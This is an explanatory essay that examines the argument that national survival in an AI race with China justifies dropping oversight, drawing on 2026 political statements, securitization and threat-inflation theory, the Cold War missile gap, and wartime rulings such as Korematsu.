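# National survival as an argument against AI oversight

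## What is the argument from national survival?

The argument from national survival, or survival argument, is the claim that a nation's survival depends on beating a rival, so oversight or debate must give way. Oversight means any outside check on the people who build or use a technology, such as laws, required tests, reporting duties, courts, and legislative inquiry. In AI policy, the nation is usually the United States and the rival is China. The argument is much older than AI. American politicians made it in the late 1950s about a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and wartime governments have used it to set aside ordinary legal limits.

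Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a short version of the argument on September 15, 2026, days after the four biggest AI companies had themselves endorsed a slowdown. *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because "we will lose our edge to China", which would affect the security of "every American family". *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he had put it more bluntly on CNN two days earlier, saying "China will overlap us".

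Johnson argued that a halt would let China take the lead from the United States, which would make Americans less safe. He gave no figure for the size of the lead or for how long a halt would have to last to eliminate it. He also did not say whether China might halt too, although he thought President Trump and President Xi needed to "make commitments to one another" on AI when they met later that month.

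Johnson also said that AI companies could slow down by themselves, and should if they wanted to. This weakens one step of the argument, because a month-long voluntary slowdown delays AI development as much as a month-long delay caused by a law. He could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown overnight, while Congress repeals laws slowly. That is a fair point, but it is an objection to rigid laws and has little to do with China.

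In the same remarks, Johnson called for independent auditors and for transparency from developers, so he did not reject all oversight. He also said that Congress is "less qualified" than the people building AI to know its details (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*), which is a further reason for caution that does not depend on China.

### The premises

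Johnson's words are a fragment of a longer argument. In full it runs like this:

1. A rival country is racing to build the most capable AI.
2. If the rival wins, the loss will be catastrophic and nobody will be able to reverse it.
3. Oversight slows our own developers enough to affect who wins.
4. There is no time to check any of this, or to look for a better policy, before acting.
5. So oversight must give way.

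Each premise has had prominent backers. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects many of their statements to argue against them. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". Leaders of both parties have warned of a catastrophic loss. Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, said that a pause for safety's sake could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the control of the People's Republic of China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "speed wins".

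The argument depends most on the premise that the loss would be irreversible. If the United States could fall behind in AI and catch up a year later, a slowdown would do some harm but would not threaten the nation's survival. Arbel and Tokson think that catching up is normal, because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. It kept its methods quiet, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

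A defender of the argument can answer that leads were short in the past because no AI could yet improve itself. A system that could do so might widen its owner's lead with every round of improvement, until the owner had a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate rivals lastingly. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement could produce a durable lead, but in May 2026 they doubted that it would. They argued that returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and that hardware and electricity would hold the leader back. The two sides disagree about a forecast, and the history of earlier weapons and software does not settle it.

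Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. It must also be true that the rival would keep racing if we slowed down, and that losing would be more dangerous than building AI without checks. Most speakers leave out this last claim, but Hegseth stated it directly: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend.)

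A little arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose that a rule raises the chance of losing the race by Δp, and that losing would do harm L. Suppose the same rule lowers the chance of an AI disaster at home by Δq, and that the disaster would do harm D. Then the rule should give way only if

Δp × L > Δq × D.

A speaker who describes how terrible defeat would be has supplied only L. If defeat and disaster would be equally bad, and the rule adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeat while removing a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, the rule is worth keeping. It would remain so unless defeat were more than five times as bad as the disaster. These numbers are invented, and the formula can just as easily favor dropping the rule. If the rule prevents only minor consumer harms and L is the loss of the country's independence, a tiny Δp is enough to justify dropping it. This is the best case for the survival argument,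 and it is a respectable one. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains security by dismantling its safety rules. Whether it does depends on the probabilities and harms involved, which somebody has to estimate.

### Cost claims, time claims and loyalty claims

The argument rarely appears in numbered form in speeches and lobbying papers. People make three different arguments under its name, often together, and each needs a different answer.

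One kind of claim is that a particular rule slows developers too much. *US-China AI Race* (2023), a critical survey by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, includes several examples. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors". A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar case against a proposed federal privacy law. A lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper in 2021 on the national security dangers of four antitrust bills. It argued that one of the bills would restrict American companies' mergers but not those of foreign rivals.

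People can check claims like these by asking, for example, whether a rule covers foreign companies that sell in the same market, or how many weeks a required test takes. Part of the privacy argument was that Chinese companies had unrestricted access to personal data, and AI Now replied that China had a growing body of data protection law. On antitrust, it noted that the Chinese government had itself acted against Alibaba and Tencent. Those replies do not prove that American privacy or antitrust rules would burden companies only slightly, since China may not enforce its data protection laws. But both sides can see what further evidence would help, and either might be right.

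A time claim is the claim that we cannot stop to debate. It rests on a survival argument's urgency claim, which is that there is a deadline and waiting is more dangerous than acting. The criminologist Ian Loader, in a reply to the security scholar Rita Floyd in *Symposium introduction*, described this as "a call to suspend the rules of political time". Some deadlines are real, and long debate in a real emergency does harm. But listeners need time to find out whether a deadline is real, and if they accept the time claim, they give up the chance to check.

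One way out is to treat the claim that there is no time as a claim about the harm delay would do. Critics can then ask when the deadline is and what the rival would gain if a committee took sixty days over the bill. Someone who knows of a real deadline ought to be able to give at least a rough answer. Supporters of oversight have deadlines of their own and can fairly be asked the same questions. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in the week of Johnson's remarks that "we should take decisive action now so that we can slow down".

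A loyalty claim is the claim that people who ask for rules help the enemy. It is easy to confuse with a cost claim because "help" can refer to an effect or to a motive. Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which a news photographer caught on camera, read in part: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." This is a claim about an effect, which an economist could study. If Zuckerberg had also suggested that supporters of a breakup were soft on China, a study of market shares could not have answered him, because he would have been talking about the supporters rather than the breakup.

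American politicians often accuse each other of being weak on foreign threats. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives an example from the 2020 presidential campaign, when Donald Trump called Joe Biden "weak on China his whole career" and Biden accused Trump of letting China manipulate him. Rosenberg also notes that politicians can suffer far more for seeming to underestimate a threat than for overestimating it. There are exceptions, as in 2012, when Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the country's biggest geopolitical threat, and the remark hurt Romney. But if Rosenberg is right about the general pattern, legislators who doubt that a danger is as great as their colleagues say have a reason to keep quiet, and voters will hear only some of the contrary evidence.

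Critics of the industry can also slip into arguing from motive. AI Now reports that twelve former defense officials signed a letter in 2021 opposing antitrust bills on security grounds, and that Politico later tied all of them to organizations with links to, or money from, big technology companies. Those ties are a good reason to check the officials' reasoning carefully, but they aren't evidence that the bills were harmless.

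The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described similar arguments in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824). He called them "fallacies of danger", arguments that raise an alarm in order to "repress discussion altogether". His examples include imputing bad motives, imputing "suspicious connections", and the official's defense, "Attack us, you attack Government". ICAR's *Political Arguments* notes that Bentham was mostly attacking conservatives, and that his "hobgoblin argument" was the cry of "No innovation!" In the AI debate, people more often raise the alarm to protect innovation from new rules. Bentham also attacked "fallacies of delay", such as "Wait a little, this is not the time", so his work doesn't support opponents of haste who only ever want more study.

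### Securitization

The best-known theory of why such claims sometimes succeed comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They called the process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes four parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, declares a threat to a referent object, which is something with a claim to survive, such as a state, an economy or a way of life. The actor has to convince an audience to accept emergency measures that it would not ordinarily allow. Until the audience agrees, the actor has only made a "securitizing move".

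Buzan and his co-authors treated the declaration as a speech act, an utterance that changes a situation as well as describing it, as when someone names a ship by saying so. The declaration typically includes a point of no return. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the logic as "if we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant", which is close to what Schumer said about falling behind everywhere.

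The theory fits the AI case imperfectly. Johnson is plainly an actor with authority, and the thing in danger is the security of American families. The audience is harder to identify, and scholars have long complained that Buzan and his co-authors left that concept vague. *'Securitization' revisited* discusses one improvement, which is to separate an audience that gives moral support from one that gives a formal mandate. Tony Blair failed to win over the British public before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but Parliament's approval was enough to go to war. Johnson needed less than Blair did, because a moratorium would take a vote of Congress and the Speaker can refuse one by not scheduling the vote.

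It is debatable whether Johnson was asking for an extraordinary measure. The standard examples are wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, whereas he was asking Congress to leave something alone. Arbel and Tokson would call that extraordinary, because the race argument exempts AI from the cost-benefit analysis applied to other technologies, from prescription drugs to cars. But American law has often left the technology industry alone without any emergency, and AI Now itself described the United States as an outlier for having so little federal privacy protection. On that view, Johnson was defending the usual practice. Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment in military systems fits the theory better, since few officials in peacetime would openly accept a weapon that might not do what its operators intend.

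### Real threats and inflated ones

The main objection to securitization theory is that some threats are real and the theory gives no way to tell which. Its followers study how speakers present threats, and they hold that an issue becomes a security matter when speaker and audience agree that it is one, not because of objective features of the danger. They point out that traffic kills more people than terrorism does, yet governments suspend civil rights only over terrorism. But ministers also announce real invasions in speeches, so studying how a threat is presented doesn't show whether it is real. Loader, who is sympathetic to the critics of securitization, admits that they mostly assume the alarm is exaggerated and seldom show that it is.

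Floyd tried to fix this by borrowing from the ethics of war. On her account, a government may securitize an issue only if five conditions hold. First, there must be an objective and sufficiently probable threat to the survival or essential character of what the government is protecting. Second, what it is protecting must be worth protecting, in that it serves basic human needs. Third, the government must be sincere. Fourth, the expected good must exceed the expected harm. Fifth, emergency measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. A smaller share of the AI market would clearly fail the first condition. Lasting domination by a foreign state would meet it, if it were probable enough. The fifth condition is also a problem for anyone who wants to drop oversight entirely, because lighter oversight might protect the lead just as well.

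Floyd's conditions are so strict that, by her own account, there may be no real case that meets them. Loader objects on practical grounds that weighing the conditions takes time, and that officials who believe there is a deadline will refuse to start. This is the time claim again, and a better list of conditions does not remove it.

A narrower concept is more useful for judging particular statements. Threat inflation means describing a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the Bush administration argued for war with Iraq, lists four signs that separate it from ordinary caution:

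- The speaker goes beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- The speaker assumes the worst on a whole range of questions that have little to do with each other.
- The speaker holds reassuring intelligence to a stricter standard than alarming intelligence.
- The speaker reasons in a circle.

Honest errors about China's chips, engineers, spies and army should overstate the threat in some cases and understate it in others, so an assessment that gives the most alarming answer to all these unrelated questions probably reflects a preference. Kaufmann took his example of circular reasoning from a real case, in which officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and treated the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

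Rosenberg uses the term more strictly, only when speakers know they are exaggerating, and calls sincere alarm "threat emphasis". The distinction matters when assigning blame but helps less in judging a claim about AI, since outsiders can check a statement against the evidence far more easily than they can find out what the speaker believed.

An argument is not false just because someone calls it rhetoric, or even because the speaker exaggerated a threat. In 1947 President Truman wanted money to keep Greece and Türkiye out of communist hands, and a senator reportedly advised his team to "scare the hell out of the American people". Dean Acheson, who later became secretary of state, acknowledged that the language had sometimes been "clearer than truth". Rosenberg counts the Red Scare at home among the harms of that campaign, and aid for rebuilding Europe among its results. The Soviet Union was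 still a dangerous rival. Rosenberg also regards China as an immense challenge to American security, while warning against the way politicians use it. The same caution applies to people who say that AI itself could kill everyone and that governments must stop it at once. They too argue that survival depends on urgent action, and if some of them exaggerate, that does not settle how dangerous the technology is.

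## Why did Americans believe in a missile gap?

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during those years, but Americans called the expected shortfall the missile gap. They feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy America's bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to strike back and open to attack or blackmail. A presidential panel warned that the next two years would be critical.

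The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, an introduction to a large release of secret documents, traces the belief to a comparison between American strength "as then programmed" and "reasonable, although erroneous" estimates of future Soviet strength. Nobody now disputes that the estimates were erroneous. Whether they were reasonable is harder to judge, because that depends on what analysts knew at the time and what they assumed where they knew nothing.

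### The bomber gap

The most famous number in the scare, 500, began as a forecast about bombers. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection made for the CIA, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of its origin. At a Moscow air show on July 13, 1955, American air attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers. Air Force Intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. It then estimated how many more the factory could produce, using the floor space shown in captured German photographs and a "learning curve", American manufacturers' rule of thumb for how output rises with practice. It also assumed that the factory ran two shifts and that the Soviets would build a second factory. In 1956 the intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers in four or five years.

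The count of 28 bombers may have been too high. At a 2011 panel, published as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that the Soviets had flown the same planes past repeatedly. Kaplan had written in 1983 that nobody had confirmed this story.

The CIA had no authority to analyze Soviet forces, but it had economists who studied Soviet factories. Led by Edward Proctor, they looked at the tail numbers of the Soviet Bison bombers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory made Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten, so the bomber forecast was about twice as high as it should have been.

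The Air Force replied that the sample was too small and that the result clashed with everything else analysts believed about Soviet aims. American studies had found that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit their presumed targets. Analysts therefore took a forecast of 500 bombers as confirming the Soviet aim, and took that aim as a reason to believe the forecast. Kaufmann lists this kind of circular reasoning among the signs of threat inflation.

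The Soviet space program ended the quarrel in the autumn of 1957. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept their view of Soviet aims, reasoning that the Soviet Union had decided to build missiles instead. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on August 26, 1957, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4. Both achievements were real, and Americans hadn't expected to come second. On November 12, U.S. intelligence agencies issued a new National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for the president. They judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 of its Atlas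 missiles ready by 1961.

A presidential panel had delivered its own warning five days earlier. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the panel grew out of a National Security Council request in April for studies of fallout shelters and other civil defense. The panel widened its task from shelters to the whole nuclear balance. More than ninety people took part, at first under H. Rowan Gaither. Illness forced him to step back in September, but the report became known by his name.

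The full text of the Gaither Report is in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), a congressional reprint. The panel saw a growing threat that "may become critical in 1959 or early 1960". It worried most about the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force whose ability to retaliate was supposed to deter an attack. In the closing passage, which appears in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Gaither Report, 1957*, the panel called the next two years critical and said the risk would be "unacceptable" if the government failed to act at once.

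The panel wanted to keep more bombers on alert, spread them over more airfields, and raise the first operational force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. It considered these measures the most valuable, and estimated that they and others for the armed forces would cost $19 billion over five years. Fallout shelters and defenses for cities would cost another $25 billion. The whole defense budget at the time was $38 billion a year.

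In the same report, the panel complained of "too few solid facts" about what the Soviets could do, and urged the government to collect more even if that meant taking risks. The panel was therefore asking for $44 billion based on intelligence it considered thin. Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, compared the report with his own recent Senate testimony and found that, with a few exceptions, he had already made all of its significant statements about Soviet capabilities there.

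President Eisenhower kept the report secret. Several panel members wanted to publish it "to alert the people", according to the National Guardian (1958), a partisan weekly. The White House did not confirm that the group existed until late November, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences* reported. The Washington Post published an account of the report on December 20, under a headline that called an "Enormous Arms Outlay" vital to survival, and the New York Herald Tribune followed two days later. Americans could not read the full text until 1973, so for fifteen years they knew that eminent people were alarmed but could not examine the evidence.

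According to a record held by ICAAD, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked the National Security Council whether the panel was right that a surprise missile attack could cripple the bombers in 1959 or 1960. In January 1958 the Council ordered a year of follow-up reports on air defense, retaliatory forces and shelters. Eisenhower maintained that the panel's conclusions mattered no more than those of other study groups, according to a newspaper article in the CIA's files. He had reason to be calm, because in 1958 he sent his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that it had rested on false assumptions about factories.

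### Khrushchev's boasts and Kennedy's campaign

Nikita Khrushchev tried to keep Americans alarmed. On February 5, 1959, he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He also bragged that its factories made missiles "like sausages". CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact in a paper that June. When Khrushchev's son asked him why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles didn't matter much: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, quotes the exchange in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

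Meanwhile, American radar in Turkey was picking up surprisingly few Soviet tests. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six ICBM firings. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the true number was much higher and that CIA staff were misleading their own director, Allen Dulles. Symington was a Democrat and a former secretary of the Air Force. Dulles had an Air Force colonel look into the charge, but he found nothing to support it. One likely explanation for Lanphier's higher number was that his sources had also counted shorter-range missiles.

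Lanphier then argued that if the Soviets had really fired only six missiles, the official estimate must be wrong. Engineers at Convair expected to test a missile at least twenty times before calling it ready, so after six tests the Soviets could not be close to deploying hundreds. He took this as a sign that the count of six was false, but over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the count was right and the estimate was wrong.

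Senator John F. Kennedy had made the gap a theme of his 1958 reelection campaign, and he used it again when he ran for president in 1960. That October he said that the Soviets had made the great breakthrough in missiles and "are going to be ahead of us" in the early 1960s. More cautiously, he also said that the evidence made neither disaster nor security certain, and that in an age of uncertainty he preferred to "err on the side of security". That is hard to object to as a general rule, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend, since some danger will always remain possible.

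### How the gap closed

Officials first backed away from the missile gap in January 1960, when Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's new defense secretary, told Congress that new estimates were based on what the Soviets would probably build rather than what they theoretically could. On that basis he saw no gap. Only a year earlier, his predecessor had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, opened a hearing in January 1960 by promising to find out why the government had changed its "yardstick".

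The evidence about Soviet missiles was still poor. The U-2 spy plane had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but Eisenhower grounded the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile bases, and flights over the Soviet Union ended permanently.

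In August the agencies made another estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They admitted that they had not positively identified any operational launch site outside the test range, but they still projected between 200 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, with the number varying by service. The document carried 36 dissenting footnotes.

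That same month, the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. By September, satellite pictures had shown that many suspected missile bases were not missile bases.

In February 1961, weeks after taking office, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that he had found no missile gap. In June, the intelligence agencies' main estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. In early September the CIA's acting director, Cabell (1961), told the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61* that this figure was "probably too high". On September 21 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and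 said the number would not rise much in the months ahead. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

### The estimates and the actual count

The table compares the main estimates with the number of launchers the CIA arrived at later in the 1960s, after studying the whole Soviet program. The figures in the first row are for missiles and the rest are for launchers.

| Estimate made in | For | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later count |
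|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 | – | 2 to 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | – | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | between the services' figures | about 200 | about 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | – | 4 |
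| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | – | 91 |

The first row comes from Thielmann. In Kaplan's account, the CIA and the Air Force agreed in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 500 missiles at the end of 1961 or 1962, and the split between the agencies came later than in Thielmann's. The forecasts in both accounts were far too high.

Historians also disagree about how many missiles the Soviets really had. The CIA's later study gives four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, and Kaplan and the historian John Prados also give four for 1961. Thielmann writes in his Arms Control Association article that the first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960 and only two were deployed by the end of that year. In 1976 congressional staff put the number at "fewer than a dozen".

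The totals probably differ because some people counted only missiles held by combat units, while others included launchers at the Soviet test range that could fire a missile in an emergency. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which contains the September 1961 estimate, explains that the low end of the estimate's range meant a few launchers, at the test range and at one other complex, perhaps Plesetsk. The high end allowed for complexes that the satellites might have missed. Even 25 launchers would have been far fewer than Americans had feared, so the disagreement over totals does not support the belief in a missile gap.

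### Why the estimates were wrong

Americans believed in a missile gap largely because they confused what the Soviets could do with what they probably would do. The agencies made a capability estimate, which was that the Soviets could have 500 missiles if they tried hard to build them. In a campaign speech, this became a prediction that the Soviets were "going to be" ahead.

Military planners have good reason to estimate an adversary's capabilities, because a government can change its intentions faster than it can build factories. The estimates of Soviet capability may even have been partly right. Cabell told the White House that the Soviets could have deployed many more ICBMs but had chosen not to. Their first model, the SS-6, was a fine space rocket but a clumsy weapon. It needed enormous support facilities and had to be fueled shortly before launch because the fuel could not stay in the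 missile for long. The Soviets built a handful and waited for a better design, a decision that even a perfect count of factory floor space would not have revealed.

People also compared the most missiles that analysts thought the Soviets might build with the number the United States had actually scheduled. Any country will look behind if its current plans are compared with its rival's maximum effort. A fair comparison would have used both countries' likely programs, or compared the Soviet maximum with the number of missiles American factories could build in a crash program.

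The Air Force benefited from high estimates of Soviet missiles, because a large Soviet force justified building a large American one, which the Air Force would run and which would give it a bigger share of the defense budget. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at the Strategic Air Command, gave briefings with photographs of barns and medieval monasteries where the Soviets might be hiding ICBMs. Photographs that showed no missiles could not disprove this theory, since the missiles were supposed to be hidden.

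The Army and Navy had an interest too, because they competed with the Air Force for money and low estimates of the Soviet missile force helped their case. CIA officials discounted those estimates for this reason, and also because the head of Naval Intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. But the Army and Navy estimates were the closest to the truth, so anyone who rejected estimates because of the motives behind them would have rejected the most accurate ones as well as the least accurate.

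The services also disagreed about what the failure to find missiles meant. In 1960 a working group checked about 95 places where the Soviets might have put missiles and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force argued that American spying had missed the rest. Army Intelligence replied in a footnote that not finding missiles was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers. A workforce that size should have left traces, even in a closed country. The CIA still estimated 400 launchers by mid-1963, because it knew that the U-2 had never covered most of the likely areas.

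Soviet secrecy and bluff reinforced Americans' belief in a missile gap. The CIA had no case officers in the Soviet Union then, and Western visitors could not travel through most of the country. According to Prados, the Soviets had also recruited an American colonel, William Whalen, who could read the National Intelligence Estimates. Khrushchev could therefore have seen how well his bluff was working.

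American secrecy also contributed to the belief. Hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies, the White House and the top of the Pentagon and State Department knew about the U-2, and nobody in Congress did. When Symington brought Eisenhower his higher test count in August 1958, the president told him that the senator's Air Force sources could not know everything that senior officials knew, but did not say what those officials knew. Symington and other Democrats were hearing leaked Air Force figures and unexplained denials from the administration, and they concluded that it was either foolish or lying. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, strategists tested their theories against supposedly cautious figures of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

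Eisenhower could hardly have published the U-2's findings without revealing his best source and admitting that American planes were violating Soviet airspace. Publication might not have settled the matter anyway, because the U-2 had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to rule out hidden missiles. But he could have told a few senior members of Congress in private, which would have given his critics some reason to doubt the leaks.

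British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence, and perhaps the same, yet their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate than the American ones, so poor information cannot fully explain the American error. But for most of the period the British did relatively poorly on the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could not reach America, so they were not simply better at the job. The two countries' analysts started from different assumptions, and both establishments were slow to give theirs up.

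### What the alarm changed

Despite the alarm, Americans still debated defense in hearings, newspapers and a presidential election. But they relied on the wrong numbers, and officials who tried to correct them came under suspicion. When Dulles presented the lower estimates to the Senate in January 1960, he faced hours of hostile questioning about why they had fallen. An agency that raised its estimates risked much less. Analysts therefore faced the same lopsided penalty that Rosenberg describes among politicians.

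The effect on weapons came slowly. Eisenhower raised defense spending only slightly in response to the Gaither Report and did not adopt its program. Kennedy won money for many of the missiles the panel had wanted, but not for most of the shelters. The United States went on to build about 1,000 ICBMs, even though Kennedy and McNamara knew by then that it was ahead. When Kennedy asked McNamara why they needed so many, the answer, according to Naftali, was political, because nobody wanted to risk the Soviets starting a big program the next day and pulling ahead in four years. A possible future gap was now the argument for more missiles, as the supposed existing gap had been in 1960.

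It is hard to say whether this made the country safer. Kaplan thinks the American buildup may have pushed the Soviets to match it, but notes that others believe they would have built their missiles regardless. Naftali traces a more immediate danger to the way the gap ended. In late 1961 the administration announced that the United States was ahead. With his bluff exposed, Khrushchev decided to put pressure on the United States around the world, which Naftali thinks led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

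### The case for the alarm

The people who raised the alarm had reason to worry. The Soviets had tested an ICBM first, they were threatening West Berlin, and their leader said that he had missiles in mass production. In the JFK Library discussion, Naftali asks how a president could "safely say" that it was all a bluff "without really good intelligence." Eisenhower did more or less say it, and he was right, but he was taking a risk. If the Soviets had been more satisfied with the SS-6 missile, they might have built enough of them to prove him wrong.

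The bombers really were vulnerable. McMillan, in *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, told the president that an enemy could knock out every Strategic Air Command base in the United States, along with the key air defenses, by hitting only about 40 targets. That would have taken fewer than 500 missiles. Even under the CIA's middle projection in August 1960, the Soviets would have enough launchers to threaten the bases by early 1961.

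The Soviets did have a large missile force, but it was aimed at Europe. The September 1961 estimate that ended belief in the gap also put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of America's NATO allies. Thielmann, who thinks the gap was a myth, still grants that the Gaither Report and the Senate hearings of 1959 led in one sense to a "necessary and overdue adjustment". Within a few years Soviet missiles could reach American cities, and Americans would have had to adjust to that under any president.

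This defense supports some of the panel's proposals much better than others. Warning radars, bombers on alert and dispersed airfields made sense against the bombers the Soviets already had, and they made sense whether the Soviets had ten missiles or 500. The panel also wanted better intelligence, which made sense too and settled the question within four years. The case for a first force of 600 ICBMs depended much more on the forecast of what the Soviets were about to build, the part of the report for which the panel had the fewest facts.

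## What happened to oversight in wartime?

The missile gap was a peacetime scare, and Congress and the newspapers argued about it throughout. During the Second World War and the Korean War, the American and British governments sometimes wanted to avoid such arguments. They claimed emergency powers, meaning legal authority to act in a crisis without the usual approvals or limits, and said there was no time for anyone to check how they used those powers. Only some courts and legislatures gave way. Enough files are now open to see how those choices turned out.

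### The removal of Japanese Americans

On February 19, 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the defense of the West Coast, used it to remove about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes, some 70,000 of them American citizens. The army sent them without a hearing to "assembly centers" and then moved most of them to camps inland.

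Fred Korematsu, a Californian whose loyalty nobody questioned, was convicted of a crime for staying in his home town. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3 in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that military leaders had seen no quick way to separate disloyal people from loyal ones, and that "time was short". He concluded that the Court could not say, in hindsight, that they had acted without justification, but he did not find that they were right.

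Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, disputed this claim of urgency. Nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the army removed the last person. Murphy thought that was plenty of time for hearings. He noted that early in the war, 112 British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months and interned only 2,000 of them.

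The British example is less reassuring than Murphy made it sound. In the summer of 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, Britain interned about 27,000 enemy aliens, including many whom the tribunals had cleared. It released most of them over the following year or so, after protests in Parliament. Still, Britain had shown that a country at war could find time for individual hearings, which was the question Murphy was asking.

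Murphy granted that Americans had a "very real fear of invasion" in early 1942 and that some Japanese Americans were disloyal. But he was struck by a line in DeWitt's report on the removal, which treated the absence of sabotage by February 1942 as a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage was coming. Air Force officers later reasoned in much the same way about Soviet missiles that had not shown up in photographs.

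Justice Robert Jackson, who also dissented, doubted that judges could ever test a general's claim of necessity. No court had taken evidence on the question, so the majority could rely only on DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement". Jackson would have left the army's decision alone but refused to enforce it with a criminal conviction. He feared that a ruling in the army's favor would outlast the war and lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

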